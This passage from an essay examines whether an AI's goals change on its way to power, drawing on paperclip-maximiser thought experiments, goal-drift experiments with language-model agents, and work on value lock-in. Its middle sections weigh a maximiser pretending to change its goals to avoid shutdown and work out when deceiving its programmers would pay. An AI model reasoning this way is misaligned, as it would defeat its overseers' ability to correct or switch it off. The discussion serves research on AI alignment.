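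Taylor also argues that as agents become more intelligent, they notice similarities they had missed and adjust their values to fit. For example, someone may think that she would not survive if all her atoms were replaced, until she learns that physics doesn't distinguish between two atoms of the same kind. Taylor observes that people who have thought a lot about such questions are more likely to accept certain surprising conclusions. This is some evidence that reflection changes values, though people who enjoy these questions may have been unusual to begin with. To adjust its values in this way, an agent would also have to care about treating similar things alike, and the maximiser may care about that only where paperclips are concerned.

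She also argues that what we can learn about an agent's values depends on what we assume about its beliefs. Suppose Kim and Lee are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The table gives their utilities for each result.

| | Chance of rain | Rain, with umbrella | Rain, without | Dry, with umbrella | Dry, without | Expected utility with umbrella | Expected utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
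| Kim | 50% | −1 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Lee | 20% | −2.5 | −10 | −0.625 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Kim thinks rain is more likely than Lee does, and Lee minds getting wet more. They both take an umbrella, and their expected utilities are identical, so we couldn't tell from this choice how they differ. Taylor concludes that if beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, we should doubt that values stay fixed. But the example works only because neither of them controls the weather. With absolute power, Kim and Lee would both keep it dry and leave their umbrellas at home, and the chance of rain would no longer affect their choice.

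Taylor's argument about concepts applies better to agents with absolute power. People describe what they want in terms of the things they believe exist, and they may have to revise those beliefs as they learn more. Modern physics describes the world in terms of particles and fields, not paperclips, so a maximiser that learned physics would have to decide what counts as a paperclip. If it decided that a copy weighing a millionth of a gram was as good as an ordinary one-gram paperclip, it could make a million times as many from the same steel. There might then be no paperclips of the kind its designers had in mind. She knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into new concepts, and suspects that there may not be one.

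This is a good reason to expect the goals of intelligent agents to change. In this example, learning causes the change, and power only determines how much of the universe the change affects. But a staple maximiser that went through the same process would probably end up with microscopic staples. Wei Dai made a similar point about AI safety in a comment on Taylor's post. He wrote that as long as superintelligences do not all end up with the same values, it seems as important as ever to give them the right ones.

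## What happens to goals on the way to power

A paperclip maximiser that took a century to become all-powerful could by then have a different goal, such as making staples. That new goal would determine what it did next, so anyone who had relied on its original design would have predicted the wrong thing. Even if the goals an agent holds when it gains absolute power determine what follows, they may not be the goals it began with.

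While an agent is gaining power, its goals can change in ways that an all-powerful agent could avoid. Others can still switch it off, so it may have to win their trust. It spends most of its time on the means to its goals, and it may come to value those means for their own sake. It is also still learning, in circumstances it does not control.

### Changing a goal to win trust

An agent that depends on others may serve its own goal better by giving up part of it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip maximiser that starts out less intelligent than a human and improves its own intelligence. When it reaches roughly human level, its programmers find out and worry that it will eventually turn them into paperclips. But they also expect it to make them rich and famous, so instead of switching it off, they ask it what would ease their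 fears.

A paperclip maximiser that fears its programmers considers promising to look after them. It realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this. It also considers pretending to have changed its goals, but thinks it is too likely to be caught. So it really changes its utility function, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want.

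We can check this bargain with some invented numbers. Suppose the programmers are 90% likely to switch the maximiser off if it keeps its goal and 10% likely to if it changes its goal, and that with the new goal it would spend half its resources on paperclips. If we count all the paperclips it could make as 1, keeping the goal is worth 0.1 and changing it is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Pretending to change would be better still if the maximiser had more than a 45% chance of getting away with it.

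In the story, the maximiser next gives equal weight to paperclips, its programmers and the rest of humanity, because people other than its programmers might also switch it off. The programmers then read that an AI might pretend to care about people until it was too strong to stop, so the maximiser rewrites its code to make its goals easier to inspect. To deter blackmailers, it makes itself strongly averse to giving in to them. By the time it can turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It even searches itself for a hidden program that its former self might have planted to change it back.

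The million-paperclip agent could ask for much less in a bargain. It needs only a tonne of steel, so it could let its programmers decide what to do with everything else.

Miller and colleagues think most such changes would meet three conditions. The agent expects that changing its goal will serve the old one better than keeping it, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. If nobody could observe the utility function, the agent could keep its goal and just behave differently. They conclude that an AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably not change its goal. With absolute power, the maximiser in the numerical example would get 1 by keeping its goal and 0.5 by changing it.

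A series of sensible bargains can leave an agent opposed to its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by each agreeing to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while surrender would leave 40 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' shared utility function, war is worth 10 and surrender is worth 20, so they surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now wants no paperclips to exist. It could have prevented this if, when it first changed its goals, it had added a strong aversion to any later change that was bad by its original goal.

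Competition among many equals could put far more pressure on goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), an earlier draft of the same paper, describes a scenario in which AIs all have the same technology and die if they fall slightly behind their neighbours. Each AI gives a share p of its utility function to being an attractive partner and the rest to its own aims. Partners can see p and reward a higher value, so competition pushes p towards 1 and the AIs' original goals nearly disappear. The AIs could agree to limit p, but each would fear that the others were secretly cheating.

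This argument is stronger than Land's. A patient maximiser could match a rival's investments and still want paperclips, but here the other AIs penalise it for what it wants, so patience would not protect it. None of these AIs is anywhere near absolute power, though. If one of them later gained it, its goals might have been shaped more by its old competitors than by its designers.

### When means become ends

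John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. We want it for what it will buy. But people associate it so closely with those things that many come to want it for itself, and would rather keep it than spend it. Mill thought something similar happens with power and fame, though he said these also give some pleasure directly.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that outlive their original purpose. One of his examples is a man who first goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker with no need to sail, and still longs for the sea. Sailing was an instrumental goal and has become a final one. If the banker gained absolute power, how he used it might depend on the work he had once done for wages.

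Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call the same change in an AI "intrinsification", as when an AI adopts making money or gaining power as a permanent objective. If this happened to every agent, instrumental convergence would support the replacement claim quite well, because a paperclip maximiser and a pi-calculator might both end up wanting computers for their own sake.

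An agent that recalculated each day which action would lead to the most paperclips would not change in this way. It would lose interest in steel as soon as steel stopped being useful. An agent that learned its behaviour through practice might be more like the banker, since practice would have reinforced the steps as well as the result.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a small example of an agent picking up something its goal doesn't require. The study tested a language-model agent moving around a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached its goal every time. But it also picked up a key in 17% of runs where the key had no use, and in 67.3% of runs where it could choose between two paths, one of which contained a useless key. These results don't show that the agent wanted keys for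 their own sake, because it may have treated the key as a clue about what the task required, as a person might.

### Tests of goal drift

Goals may also drift when the agent has made no bargain and no means has replaced them. Researchers usually test language-model agents for goal drift by looking for behaviour that departs from the goal in the agent's instructions. Such behaviour is easier to measure than a change in what the agent wants, but it can also result from forgetfulness or incompetence.

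Arike and colleagues had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and these goals conflicted. The agent could buy and sell shares at each step, which represented three months. It also received news reports and emails encouraging it to pursue the other goal, but none ordered it to switch. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent put into investments suited to its assigned goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

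The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply instructed to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when simply instructed to minimise emissions. Scores fell considerably when the instructions also included a statement that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Emails were most effective when they appealed to the agent's wish to be helpful or avoid harm, for example by describing pension funds that needed better returns.

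Another test is more like an agent's rise to power, because the agent had to pursue a means for a long time and then return to its original goal. Its final goal was low emissions, but it was to seek profits until the fund reached a certain size. It had to notice for itself when the fund had reached that size, and it then had ten steps to buy low-emission shares and sell the others.

All four models drifted more after seeking profits for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases scored zero for drift in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps of seeking profits, although in the hardest tests it kept a few shares it should have sold. The models were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones.

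To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit-seeking period with one long message that repeated a single fragment of text. Most drift scores were much lower, so the distance from the original instructions could not explain most of the drift. Next, they replaced the agent's past replies and actions with random nonsense. The more nonsense an agent saw in its own record, the worse it did afterwards, which suggests that the agents were copying patterns from their past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they were copying, their drift came more from habit than from valuing profit for its own sake, as Mill's miser values money.

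*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models. Under pressure alone, GPT-4o mini still drifted over 30 steps, but the newer models hardly drifted. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, and gave its record to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal.

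In Menon and colleagues' version of the return test, the agent had to minimise emissions first and then maximise profits. When a newer model took over from GPT-4o mini after a first phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they did not sell the green ones. The researchers count this as drift because the instructions explicitly required using the whole budget, though it could also be described as carrying out the new goal incompletely.

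An agent's record can also keep it pursuing an old goal. When the goal in their instructions changed partway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the previous one.

The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, the agents had to put insured patients first, despite pressure from messages and patients' deaths to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions and recovered better from GPT-4o mini's record than they had in the fund task. A drift score measures only how closely an agent keeps to its assigned goal, and many people would have preferred these agents to treat the sickest first.

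### Drifting towards earlier values

Some agents drift towards values they already had. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models twelve programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule was to speed up a payment service by skipping a security check, but the code contained comments in favour of keeping it. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It drifted far less when the rule was to keep the check and the comments were in favour of skipping it.

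Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models more readily abandon rules that conflict with values they hold strongly, such as security. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, since it drifted away from protecting people's privacy when told in comments that the data would be more useful without that protection. The study covered only three pairs of values, and the researchers say some of the rules were rather contrived.

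GPT-5 mini presumably learned to value security in training, before anyone told it to skip the check. If so, its behaviour was both a drift from its instructions and a return to its earlier goals. Someone who knew only the instructions would have predicted this behaviour badly, but might have done better knowing what the training had rewarded.

It is often unclear whether an agent has drifted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that agents have to adapt their smaller goals as they work, which blurs the line between drift and acceptable adaptation, and that testers still have no standard criterion for telling them apart. An agent may also remain committed to a goal but lose track of what it refers to. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls this binding drift, as distinct from commitment drift. A paperclip maximiser with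 binding drift might still be trying to make paperclips but produce hairpins instead.

### What the tests can show about stronger agents

These experiments show that agents can depart from a goal nobody has told them to abandon, and that they are more likely to do so after spending a long time on a means to it. The experiments don't show how often a far stronger agent would do the same. Arike and colleagues tested only goals that came from instructions, and a goal that an agent acquired in training may be much harder to dislodge. They also advise against using their test to compare future models, because it was too easy for the best of the four models they tested.

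Even rare changes in an agent's goal could matter over a long rise to power. Suppose an agent has to pass through 100 stages, with a 1% chance at each that its goal permanently changes. The chance that it still has its original goal at the end is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Failure along the way wouldn't necessarily filter out the agents whose goals had changed, because power is useful for making staples as well as paperclips. An agent that switched from one to the other halfway could keep gaining power at the same speed. Instrumental convergence therefore makes goal changes harder to notice, because the agent's behaviour might not change until it had all the power it needed.

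A capable agent would have a reason to guard against drift in its goals, but it would have to notice the drift in time, and the agents that kept their green shares apparently did not. Menon and colleagues add that we may not want agents to become too good at preventing drift, because an AI that can't hold on to a goal for long would also struggle to carry out a long deception.

### Whether power corrupts people or reveals them

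Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt, which would mean that a person's goals change as he gains it. Robert Caro, Lyndon Johnson's biographer, has said that what power always does is reveal. In that case, the person already had the goals but was not free to act on them.

Several psychologists have found evidence for Caro's view. In *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001), Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh compared people who tend to respond to others' needs with people who expect a fair return for what they give. In one experiment, they seated participants in either the professor's or the visitor's chair in a professor's office. The participants then chose some exercises to do and left the rest for somebody else. In the professor's chair, those who cared about others' needs took on more of the work, while the others took on less.

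Galinsky and colleagues found in five experiments (*Power reduces the press of the situation*, 2008) that people who felt powerful were less influenced by their surroundings. For example, they conformed less to other people's opinions. When they negotiated, they were influenced more by their own cooperative or competitive leanings and less by their opponent's reputation.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues asked 102 students to write about either a time when they had felt powerful or an ordinary day, and then to decide how many points to take from a shared pool. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points each, regardless of how important being a moral person was to them. Among those who wrote about power, students for whom it was very important took about 5.5, and the rest took about 7.5. The students' values therefore predicted their behaviour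 better when they felt powerful.

We should be cautious about these results. Bargh is also known for an experiment in which reading words associated with old age made people walk more slowly, and Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2012 with 120 participants and automatic timing. Using a chair or a memory to make people feel powerful may be similarly unreliable. The power experiments also lasted only minutes, while a president has years in which flattery and lack of criticism might change what he wants. So even if power reveals people's goals at first, it could corrupt those goals later. We also don't know whether an AI would respond to power as people do.

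### When goals stop changing

Once an agent is too powerful for anyone else to alter, the goals it has at that point may last for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future, and would allow institutions to pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

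An agent could preserve its goals almost perfectly, even though everything physical decays, because digital information can be repaired. Suppose a description of the agent's goals takes up a billion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about a thousand errors a year. If the agent instead kept nine copies and reset each bit to the majority value once a year, a lasting error would require at least five copies to flip the same bit in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of this happening anywhere in the description within a trillion years is about one in eight million.

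An agent that preserved the exact wording of its goals could still come to interpret them differently. Taylor's argument about concepts suggests that learning more physics might change what the agent counted as a paperclip. It could reduce this risk by keeping copies of itself from when it gained power and asking them to approve its later decisions. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be feasible, so an agent that wanted its values to keep developing could presumably let them.

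An agent can lock in its goals without absolute power if it has enough to stop others from interfering. Lock-in would preserve the effects of accidents and bargains as well as whatever remained of the agent's original goals. If the maximiser in Miller and colleagues' story reached this point while giving humanity a third of the weight, we might benefit for as long as the lock-in lasted. If it had just surrendered to the AI that hated paperclips, it could spend a trillion years preventing anyone from making them.
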